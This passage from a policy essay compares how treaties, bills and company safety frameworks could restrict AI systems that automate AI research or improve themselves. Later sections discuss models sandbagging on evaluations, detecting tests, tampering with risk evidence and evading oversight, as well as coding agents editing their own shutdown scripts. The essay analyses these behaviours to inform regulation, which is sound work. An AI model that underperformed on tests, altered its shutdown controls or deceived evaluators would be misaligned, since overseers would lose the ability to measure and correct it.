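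At the slower rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² a little over four years from now. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform that many operations in about a week, and the treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. At the faster rate, the same hundredfold drop would take less than 14 months. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

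Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. An approach to AI outside machine learning might need far less still.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a strict cap on computing power might slow algorithmic research without a separate ban. The evidence for this is weak. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in training two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could still have made half of them if nobody had been able to use more than eight H100s, and half is a lot to leave unrestricted. The study covers only methods for a model's first and largest stage of training,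 however, and a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research, because the computing power used for the more expensive innovations has doubled each year.

People outside MIRI have reached similar conclusions about hardware. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that if governments banned new data centres, AI companies would put the money and talent into algorithms instead. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models. But it notes that governments seldom try to monitor or shape algorithmic research, partly because they worry about harming innovation and lack the capacity to oversee it.

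The draft treaty also restricts research that would undermine verification, even if it doesn't make AI more capable. A method for training across hundreds of small clusters in different cities might produce a model no better than one trained in a single building, but inspectors looking for large data centres would miss the clusters. More efficient chips pose a similar problem, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. The rule therefore also restricts an engineer who works on such chips only to reduce a data centre's carbon emissions.

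### Cases A to E without autonomy, approval or "self"

A court applying Article VIII would not have to decide what a "material stage" of research is, whether an engineer's approval was genuine, or which model counts as another's successor. In case C, agents that spend the night looking for a much better training algorithm are doing restricted research, as an engineer doing the same work would be. The engineer's approval of the plan is no defence and might help to prove responsibility. In case A, writing the new training code is restricted work if the code represents a significant advance in method, whether the engineer or the AI assistant writes it.

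Case B now depends on the size of the gain. AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is hardly dramatic, so that work would probably be lawful. AlphaEvolve's change to the design of Google's AI chips would be restricted if it made them any more efficient. This reverses the result under *A Narrow Path*, which could cover the kernel but not the chip design.

Case D exposes a loophole in Article VIII, which restricts the search for better methods but doesn't clearly cover the repeated use of old ones. If the two models generate and grade each other's training data by a well-known method, arguably nobody is doing research, so the pair could keep improving until they reached the treaty's limits on training. Case E is similar, because a company can use a familiar method and still get a model that is unexpectedly good at AI research. The treaty avoids the dispute over what "self"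 means, but a court would have to decide where research ends and routine engineering begins.

### How inspectors would check

Article IX requires each state to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the boundary of what is prohibited, penalises violations and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. States would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

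These methods work best if frontier development depends on only a few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. One member of MIRI's team guessed that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. A broader definition of restricted research would make the task much larger, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

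Inspectors could also look for the results of forbidden work. Training runs above 10²² operations would be limited to techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each run in writing. An unlisted technique in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. This is probably the treaty's best check, because inspectors don't have to guess what a researcher is thinking about. But it does not cover small experiments, where many useful ideas start.

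The United States or China could veto a surprise inspection of its own laboratory, which is a serious weakness in the treaty. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed by consensus. The apparent earlier draft required only a majority. Both countries would still have their intelligence services, and the treaty allows sabotage or military action as a last resort, but these are drastic substitutes for an inspection. Barnett adds that states unwilling to open military data centres may be just as unwilling to open classified research programmes.

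Most of these checks are also designed for research done by people. Barnett concludes that restrictions focused on human researchers would be "far less effective" if AI systems could automate the work. Inspectors can interview a company's employees, but that may reveal little if AI agents come up with the ideas. The treaty also lets companies keep running existing models, and its chip monitoring is mainly meant to distinguish running a model from training one. Using agents to design a new training algorithm only involves running them, so to a monitor it may look much like a chatbot answering customers.

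Scher and colleagues judged that models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much in this way. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest this judgement is now out of date. Article VIII applies equally to people and machines, but it would become much harder to enforce as machines did more of the research.

### Precedents in secrecy law and arms control

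The closest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without access to government documents. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions. Scher and colleagues also cite export controls, which the US government used until 1996 to restrict the spread of cryptography.

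These laws mostly control who may learn or use a result. The US government kept building nuclear weapons after 1946, whereas MIRI wants governments to stop their research as well. A closer precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But the biologists set those voluntary limits themselves, and nobody asked them to give up the main aim of a large industry.

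For verification, Scher and colleagues borrow surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their precedent for tracking researchers' jobs is the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. A similar programme for AI researchers would cost more, because AI companies pay far better than Soviet weapons laboratories did, but it would be a gentler way than the threat of prison to keep researchers from joining a secret project.

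The precedents show that governments can restrict dangerous knowledge, at least for a time, but not that they could halt a commercial field in which thousands of people already know the methods. Aaron Scher similarly said in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the precedents do not make the treaty easy but show that its measures are "not totally unprecedented".

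### The cost to human researchers

Unlike a ban on automated research, Article VIII might prohibit a professor from inventing a better training algorithm, even if the professor uses no AI tools and has no interest in superintelligence. States would also have to prevent people from teaching or publishing banned research, so the rule could apply to graduate seminars and journals as well as laboratories. One footnote suggests that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

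In the United States, a ban on publication would face a constitutional challenge. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine violates the right to free speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech, though the government may still restrict protected speech for strong enough reasons. Preventing human extinction would surely be a strong reason, but the government would have to persuade a judge that a particular paper on training algorithms contributed to that danger.

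Someone would also have to predict which results will advance general capability, and the transformer shows how hard this is. Its inventors introduced it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages. At the start, their project might have qualified under Article VIII as research on a specific application, which the treaty encourages. It produced one of the largest general advances in the history of AI. The treaty requires secure channels for reporting and containing such accidental advances, but containing the transformer would also have meant keeping a better translation method secret.

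Scher and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it. But they argue that superintelligence will arrive through algorithms if governments limit only computing power. They hope the restriction will do negligible harm outside AI, although it may have to be somewhat broad within AI. In the 2026 conference version, they also acknowledge that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

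They think the greater authoritarian risk comes from continuing as now, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. To prevent abuse of the treaty, they suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. The comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is fairly likely without a treaty. For anyone who thinks it is far off, the treaty would certainly restrict science to prevent a remote danger. The boundary between controlled and banned research is still unwritten, so even supporters cannot yet tell how much ordinary science would be lost.

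### Whether to exempt safety research

Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, but it doesn't restrict work that leaves capability unchanged, such as a study of why a model lies. Article IV lets the coalition authorise special training runs for safety evaluations, among other purposes, but this does not lift the restrictions on research. What appears to be an earlier draft provided for voluntary contributions to safety research, but the later text omits this provision. Yet Scher and colleagues would make the end of the halt depend partly on a years-long record of success in safety research.

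An exemption matters when safety work also makes AI more capable, and the best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could teach an AI system by choosing between pairs of its attempts. They saw this as a step towards safer AI because engineers often fail to capture what they want in a formula, and a system trained on a bad formula learns the wrong behaviour.

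In 2022 OpenAI used the technique to make its language models follow instructions. Human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, though one can argue that the training only made existing abilities easier to use. The same approach helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A regulator could hardly have predicted this in 2017, when researchers were using the technique to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play video games.

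In case F, suppose the agents are looking for a way to make models more honest and find a method that also cuts the cost of training by three quarters. Without an exemption, the method is restricted because the saving is dramatic, regardless of the agents' aim.

A broad exemption would cover all work done for safety, including its results, so the company could use the method in its next model and keep the whole saving. To stop it, an inspector would have to prove that the research had some purpose other than safety, which would be hard because the agents were looking for a way to make models honest. At least for its main offence, the UK bill avoids this dispute by ruling out the defence that the work was meant to bring benefits.

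A narrow exemption could cover only named types of work on existing models, under a fixed limit on computing power. The company would have to report any finding that raised capability and keep it out of training until the regulator had reviewed it. In case F, the agents could continue their work on honesty, but the company could not use the saving. This works well if the honesty technique can be separated from the saving. If the method makes models honest and cheap to train for the same reason, the regulator must either withhold a useful safety technique or release a fourfold saving to everyone who reads the paper.

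Supporters of an exemption for automated safety research can point out that a halt may not last. Scher and colleagues list ways their agreement could fail, such as a secret state project. If the world has only a few years, it should do as much safety research as possible in that time, and AI agents could do far more of it than the small number of human specialists. The treaty also allows companies to run existing models, so using those models for safety work would not require anyone to train a more dangerous one.

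Scher and colleagues doubt that automated safety research would succeed. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the systems doing the research, or be able to get useful work from systems they didn't trust. Scher and colleagues concede that such a plan "might work" if companies were far more cautious than they are, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

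This is a good argument against a short halt that relies on agents to finish the safety work. It is much weaker against letting agents help during a long halt, since people could check the results slowly and discard any they did not understand. A narrow exemption for existing models therefore seems reasonable if the reviewers do not work for the company and the agents cannot apply their own findings to training. A broad exemption would let a company continue the research that the treaty is meant to stop.

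Even the narrow exemption becomes riskier as the agents improve, because designing experiments and writing training code are useful for both safety and capability research. Barnett classes a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could automate enough AI research to produce a directly dangerous successor, and argues that governments should prevent anyone from training such a model. Once such a model exists, a few chips may be enough to run a copy, and no government can easily prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Preventing its training would require a rule about what the model can do, whether or not anyone uses it for research.

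## Forbidding a capability: models able to improve themselves or do AI research

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act could become such a rule, depending on its final wording. The plan would outlaw "models that recursively self-improve", as well as models that alter their own basic goals, the measures that contain them or the means of shutting them down. Stan reports that the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency "approves the activity". This is a journalist's paraphrase of Khanna's summary, and the plan doesn't count as legislation until Khanna publishes a text. The ban seems to be a late addition. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described a five-step plan that Khanna had posted in early September, and mentioned certification of new models, company liability, criminal penalties and a new agency, but no ban on self-improvement.

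### Models that improve themselves and models that could

The phrase "models that recursively self-improve" could describe conduct or an ability. A model that could rebuild itself but never has is lawful if the phrase describes conduct, but unlawful as soon as it exists if the phrase describes an ability. The word "recursively" also implies more than one round of improvement, so if the rule covers only conduct, a company might not break it until its improved model had started on the next improvement.

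The reports of Khanna's plan support reading it as a ban on conduct or as a ban on a capability. An agency that approves an "activity" is judging conduct. But the agency would also license the training of models, and since it can't judge the conduct of a model that hasn't been trained, it would have to assess what the model is likely to be able to do. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls the measure a "temporary ban on recursive AI", which sounds like a ban on a kind of system. The most likely result is a ban on conduct combined with a licence that depends on ability.

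Many coding agents could edit the script that shuts them down if they had permission to change files on their own machine. A company can remove that ability in a minute by withdrawing the permission. Research ability is harder to remove because it comes largely from the model's weights. Banning models that can change their own shutdown controls would therefore mostly regulate permissions, while banning models that can improve themselves would regulate which models companies may train.

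According to Stan, the criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. If "deploy" means release to customers, a company could run a self-improving model on its own computers without committing that offence, although it would still need a licence to train the model. Khanna also wants independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory who report directly to the agency, and they might notice such a model. The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so a fifth company with an equally capable model might get less attention.

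Khanna could take a plain capability rule from the Sanders-Casar bill's phrase "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI R&D. But the phrase doesn't specify how to recognise that capacity. AI companies have put more effort into working that out than legislators have.

### An engineer, a scientist or the whole staff

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies that name dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take when a model acquires them. The frameworks began as voluntary, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, they helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. A definition that a company wrote for its own use may therefore end up in a statute.

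OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Fixing the date is a good choice because researchers' current output already includes help from the previous model. If OpenAI used current output as the baseline, the threshold would rise with every release and models might never cross it.

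The word "impact" is less helpful because it seems to describe what happens when people use the model. A very capable model that nobody has used yet has had no impact. OpenAI presumably means the impact the model would have if people used it, but a statute would need to specify this.

A model reaches the Critical level if it is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. One sign of this is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and the other is a set speed of progress. OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman", which could mean better than a typical scientist or better than every scientist. Before April 2025, OpenAI treated self-improvement as part of a wider category called Model Autonomy. It separated the two because rapid, hard-to-track acceleration is a distinct danger that needs its own tests. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework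 was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic has changed its comparison much more. The lower of the two AI research thresholds in its March 2025 policy was the ability to fully automate entry-level work. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

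Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the version that took effect in July no longer sets the threshold at entry-level work. A model now crosses the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost. The threshold also covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation.

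Raising the threshold from a junior employee's work to that of the whole research staff is a large change. A model that could do everything the staff do except choose which projects to abandon would have passed the entry-level test long ago, but it would not be a full substitute for the staff, and only the test based on speed could still apply. Anthropic accepts that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds "may be sensible".

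Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its own capability levels for machine-learning research. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. This test is easier to pass than Anthropic's if "any team" means at least one team, but the two tests are about equally hard if it means whichever team the tester picks. In April 2026 Google DeepMind supplemented its critical capability levels with "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the update, calls the tracked levels an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

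| Threshold | The model's research ability is compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman" research scientist, or a set speed | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, lower threshold of 2025 | An entry-level AI researcher | A written case that the company has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals |
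| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company's entire research staff, or a set speed | Security projects, monitoring and published risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, automation level of 2025 | A team of Google's AI researchers | Security and other precautions |

### Crossing a company's own threshold

None of these thresholds makes a model unlawful to build. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to a prohibition because it requires a halt, but only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. At the High level, the only precaution OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement is tighter security. For a High rating in hacking, it also lists safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. It is odd that the list for self-improvement doesn't include those safeguards, since a model that speeds up AI research would also do most of its work inside the company.

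According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy went further, committing the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in the February rewrite. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company will still delay development if it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every rival.

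OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protections. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and confirm that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable for a single company facing competitors, but the exception also gives legislators a reason to set the thresholds themselves, because a law would bind the rivals too.

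The July policy also covers models that customers never see. Anthropic's risk reports must include internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this means every internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has already publicly analysed. If Anthropic heavily redacts a report on a model that has crossed the research threshold, outside experts must review the report. A regulator could adopt these duties with little change, and they would fill the gap that the word "deploy" may leave in Khanna's plan.

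### The skills in clause 5 of the UK bill

The UK bill treats dangerous skills separately from dangerous research. Clause 5 defines a precursor skill as a capability in which greater proficiency is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence. The Secretary of State, the minister responsible, must name four such skills in regulations: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. A system has a skill only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction.

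AI research is not one of the four skills, because ControlAI put it in clause 6 as an objective. It would easily fit the definition of a skill, since a model that can do AI research alone is one of the strongest signs that superintelligence is near. A Secretary of State who wanted a capability rule could therefore add it with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

The "high-risk technology" skill might already cover some AI research. This is the ability to independently "design, produce, modify or procure" technologies that present a substantial risk to public safety or national security. A superintelligent system, as the bill defines it, can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom, so a model able to design one would have this skill almost by definition. A prosecutor could also argue that a model has the skill if it can train a very good hacking model, because the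 hacking model endangers national security.

The argument is weaker for ordinary research. A model that can make a customer-service chatbot 10% better can do AI R&D, but the chatbot isn't dangerous. The bill's examples of high-risk technology are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with weapons, vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples that accompany it, and software that improves other software has little in common with these. The words "including, in particular" make the list less restrictive, but a judge would also notice that ControlAI dealt with AI research separately in the next clause. The safer conclusion is that clause 5 covers AI research only where the resulting system would itself be dangerous.

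Clause 5 is also overbroad in a way unrelated to research. The definition includes the ability to "procure" technology, and cars are vehicles capable of causing physical harm, so a shopping assistant that can choose and order a car without much supervision arguably has a precursor skill.

The bill, however, restricts only improvements in skills, so a model that is already very good at hacking can stay as it is. Developers must take precautions to avoid any "material" improvement, which means one that an expert would consider a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. Clause 5 is therefore part of a hybrid rule, because it identifies a capability and other clauses regulate the activity of increasing it.

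The expert needs a baseline for measuring the increase, and the bill doesn't specify one. A model trained from scratch is arguably a new system that begins with no skills, so almost any ability would be a meaningful increase. If the expert instead compares each model with the company's previous one, the company could release a slightly better model every month without any single release counting as a meaningful increase.

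### Acting before anyone uses the ability

The best argument for a capability rule is that it can apply early. An activity rule forbids automated research, so a company breaks it only when the research begins. By then the company has a model that can do the work of many researchers, and the company can start thousands of copies in an afternoon. A capability rule lets a regulator intervene while there is still only one model on one company's computers.

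A capability rule also takes account of theft. A company might keep a promise never to use its best model for AI research, but a thief who copied the weights would not be bound by that promise. A law that regulated only the company's conduct would not address this risk before the theft. The risk probably explains why security is the first precaution in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

Enforcement may also be simpler, because inspectors would test the model. They wouldn't need to find out whether an engineer read the agents' plan before approving it, or whether a night's work was one stage of research or 40. The legality of a Claude model that ported itself to a new chip (case B) would depend on what the model can do, regardless of how closely anyone supervised it.

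The drawback of this simplicity is that a capability rule ignores how people use a model. If the engineer in case A, the overnight agents in case C and the safety researchers in case F all use the same model, the rule treats all three the same, even though the engineer reviews every line. Customers who would never do AI research also lose the model. A hospital might want it for checking software, but the programming skill that makes it useful there also makes it useful for AI research. A capability rule is therefore much harsher than an activity rule on people who have a useful model and behave well.

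### What a test can establish

A capability rule also depends on a test, and research ability is hard to test because the same weights can produce quite different results depending on the tools around them. A Gemini model that only answered questions in a chat window, for example, could not have found AlphaEvolve's faster kernel by repeated trial. If a law forbids having a "model" with research ability, a court has to decide whether Gemini has that ability or only AlphaEvolve as a whole does.

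Simple tools can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a task. With an automatic checker to pick out any success, a model that succeeds at a research task in 10% of attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of completing it in 20 independent attempts. An inspector who allowed only one attempt would therefore underestimate what a company could do with the model. The gain is smaller when no reliable checker exists, such as when judging whether a line of research is worth pursuing. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques like these, including taking the best of several attempts.

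OpenAI tries to avoid this mistake by testing with the best tools available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Even so, it treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do. This approach is sensible for a company but a problem for a law, because a test can prove that a model has a forbidden ability but not that it lacks one. A model might pass in January and fail in June because someone published better software for running agents, even though nobody had changed its weights. If the developer had released the weights, everyone who had downloaded them would then have an unlawful model.

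A statute could limit this problem by specifying the conditions of the test. For example, it could test whether a model can complete certain research tasks within 30 days, using publicly available tools and a fixed computing budget. Anthropic's condition about cost partly does this. A model that couldn't complete the tasks would pass, but a company with much more computing power than the test allowed could still use it to do forbidden things, so the budget would need to be close to what the largest companies can spend.

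Tests can also underestimate a model that sandbags, or performs below its ability. A developer could train a model to do badly on well-known research tasks, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Sandbagging could also come from the model itself, if training has taught it to behave differently when it seems to be under evaluation.

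Anthropic does not guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommendations on misaligned AI, because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also warns that once a model crosses the research threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. Evaluators would then have to ask whether the model being tested, or a closely related one, had tampered with the evidence.

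Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators can respond to sandbagging either by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it were not sandbagging. Google DeepMind has a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to understand its circumstances and evade oversight. The company placed it beside the machine-learning research levels when it merged research and misalignment into one domain. Grouping them makes sense because a low score on a research test is weaker evidence of low ability when the model can tell it is being tested.

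A capability rule would work better if enforced by a licensing agency, such as the one Khanna proposes, than through a new crime of possessing a capable model. Tests may not settle whether a model has the prohibited capability. After testing a model for hacking ability, for example, OpenAI announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A licensing agency could refuse approval on that basis, since it can require the developer to prove that the model is safe. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model has the ability, and OpenAI's statement falls far short of that.

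Who tests the model also matters. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no external evaluators. The critique proposes halting development when an independent body judges that a model has reached a time horizon of two months. METR calculates this horizon from how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

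The proposal specifies a number and an outside evaluator, which the companies' thresholds for research ability mostly lack. But someone has to establish how long the tasks take people. If the test had 50 two-month tasks and one person attempted each, they would need more than eight years of work in total. A long software project also differs somewhat from research, so a model might reach the threshold without being able to choose a good experiment.

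### Case E: a research ability nobody planned

Case E is the hardest for a capability rule to handle. A company trains a model on mathematics and programming to sell as a coding assistant. Training ends on 1 March, and the company releases the model a week later. On 1 April an employee tries it on research tasks, and it does about as well as a good research engineer. Nobody set out to create this ability, and no AI did AI research to produce it.

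Under a strict ban on having such a model, the company has been breaking the law since 1 March, although it couldn't have known until April. Its customers may have broken the law too if the ban covers possession. Making it an offence only if they knew about the capability would protect them, but it would also give the company a reason not to test. The law can avoid this by requiring the test at fixed points during training and again before anyone uses the model. Not running the test would be an offence in itself, and a company that got an unexpected result would have to report it and secure the weights.

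OpenAI's framework comes fairly close to this. It applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The coding assistant would therefore go through automated tests before release. If the tests showed High ability, OpenAI would have to tighten security but could still sell the model. Anthropic's threshold would probably not apply, because matching one engineer is far from replacing the entire research staff. The entry-level threshold it used in 2025 might well have applied.

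If Khanna's plan is read as banning conduct, the assistant is lawful because it has never improved itself. If the plan is read as banning ability, the assistant's legality depends on how much "recursively self-improve" requires. A good research engineer can help build a better model but usually can't do it alone, so an assistant of equal ability might not count, though a thousand copies working together might.

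The UK bill does not treat AI research as a precursor skill, so only its other clauses would currently apply to the company. If a Secretary of State added AI research to clause 5, the bill would deal with case E more directly than any of the other texts. Clause 13 requires rules on abilities that are not precursor skills but are likely to produce "transferable gains" in one. For AI research, mathematics and programming are obvious examples. The company would have to identify and manage that risk before training, which is fair when the transfer is so predictable.

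Under Clause 8, the court would also presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence if the company's work had materially improved a model's research skill, even unintentionally. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable company would have acted differently. The court would also consider whether the company had ignored warnings or test results. A company that found the ability through testing on 1 April and kept selling the model would be in a much worse position than one that withdrew it that day.

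The precautions might be too broad. Clause 13 also requires measures to ensure that training does not reward behaviour that contributes to proficiency in a precursor skill. Writing good code contributes to proficiency in AI research, so if AI research were a precursor skill, the clause, read literally, would stop companies from training coding assistants. The bill requires burdens to be proportionate to the risk, and a minister would surely use this to permit ordinary coding tools, but the minister would then have to decide how good at programming a model may become.

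Once the company has found the ability, it has few good options. It can delete the model and lose what it spent on training, or guard the weights and sell only limited access. In June, Anthropic tried to limit outsiders' use of Claude for frontier AI research, but such limits leave the ability available to the company's own staff. The company could also try to train the research ability out of the model, but if that ability consists mostly of mathematics and programming, this would probably make the model worse at coding.

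## Forbidding an outcome: superintelligence, or progress above a set speed

A ban on superintelligence would not affect the coding assistant in case E, which is only about as good at research as one engineer. A rule that forbids an outcome does not restrict the method, so its drafter must define the outcome but not research, approval or "self". In most proposals, the forbidden outcome is a superintelligent system, while OpenAI and Anthropic have also set thresholds for the speed of progress.

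### Four definitions of superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence sets the highest capability threshold, describing superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed every scientist at science but was worse than a good comedian at writing comedy might not meet this definition.

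The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system only has to meet one. Under the first, it must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. If an evaluator divides intellectual work into 100 domains, a system that wins in 55 is superintelligent under the bill but not under the statement. If those 55 include twelve kinds of programming, the evaluator could reverse the bill's result by merging them into one domain, since the system would then win in only 44 of 89. The result also depends on which human the system has to beat. Current models already outdo an average adult at many written tasks, but outdo the best specialist at far fewer.

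The second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In the first summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, disempowerment included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Overthrowing a government is hard, but an effective disinformation campaign might undermine one.

Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft UK bill defines superintelligence only by a system's power, not by its intelligence. A system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. The clause doesn't specify whether the system must be able to do this to all four or only one. If one is enough, a hacking program that could shut down every police control room might qualify, even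 if it could do nothing else. It is also unclear whether "can" refers to what the system could do as its owners hold it or to what it could do if it got out. On the first reading, a system that outthinks every scientist might not qualify while it is kept in a secure laboratory.

The advantage of this definition is that courts have long experience with national security and none with "cognitive performance" across most domains. But nobody could safely run a conclusive test of whether a system meets the definition, so a prosecutor would have to rely on simulations and expert opinion.

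ControlAI used a different definition in an earlier proposal with Sobel, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines a superintelligent system as one that can act on its own to endanger national security, escape human control and "upend international stability". A system must be able to do all three, so the hacking program would probably not meet this definition. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, but it did not forbid anyone to build anything.

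| Text | What makes a system superintelligent | Self-improvement in the definition | Automating research before that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None | Permitted, unless it counts as "development" |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Beats humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | None | Forbidden by the separate ban on precursors |
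| UK bill, clause 3 | Could seriously damage UK security by defeating the authorities | None | Forbidden by a separate offence, unless people approve each material stage |
| Kill-switch amendment | Could compromise security, escape oversight and upend stability | None | Permitted |

### Automating research up to the line

Going by the definitions alone, a company could let AI agents do all its research without breaking any of these rules until the agents produced a superintelligence.

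The word "development" may narrow that gap. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which takes years, and a company that has announced superintelligence as its goal is arguably developing it from the first training run. The American sponsors' summary also includes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. Such a company would therefore be at greater legal risk than a rival that automated the same research but talked only about better coding tools. Companies would presumably respond by removing superintelligence from their stated goals.

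It is also unclear what anyone could do once a company had crossed the line. In case C, the agents might cross it at three in the morning, six hours before the engineer arrives to approve the results. The new American department would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", but a system that meets the bill's second definition could disempower humanity, and one that meets clause 3 could defeat the police. Officials could destroy such a system only if it had not yet used its abilities against them. A ban on superintelligence therefore has to work almost entirely by deterring people from building it, which is a good reason for both bills to restrict some earlier step as well.

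### Precursors and easy modifications

The American bill restricts earlier steps by listing six precursor characteristics, which it defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI R&D. According to Reason, the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. The ban on precursors covers internal as well as external deployment, so a company could not avoid it by using an automated researcher only in-house.

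Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists other precursors, including the capacity to deceive humans and a system's capacity to modify its own functions. The second is the closest item on the reported list to "self-improvement", and it raises the same problems as the word "self". A coding agent that edits its own instruction file after a mistake has arguably modified its own functions. The two models in case D may be improving each other quickly, but neither has modified its own functions.

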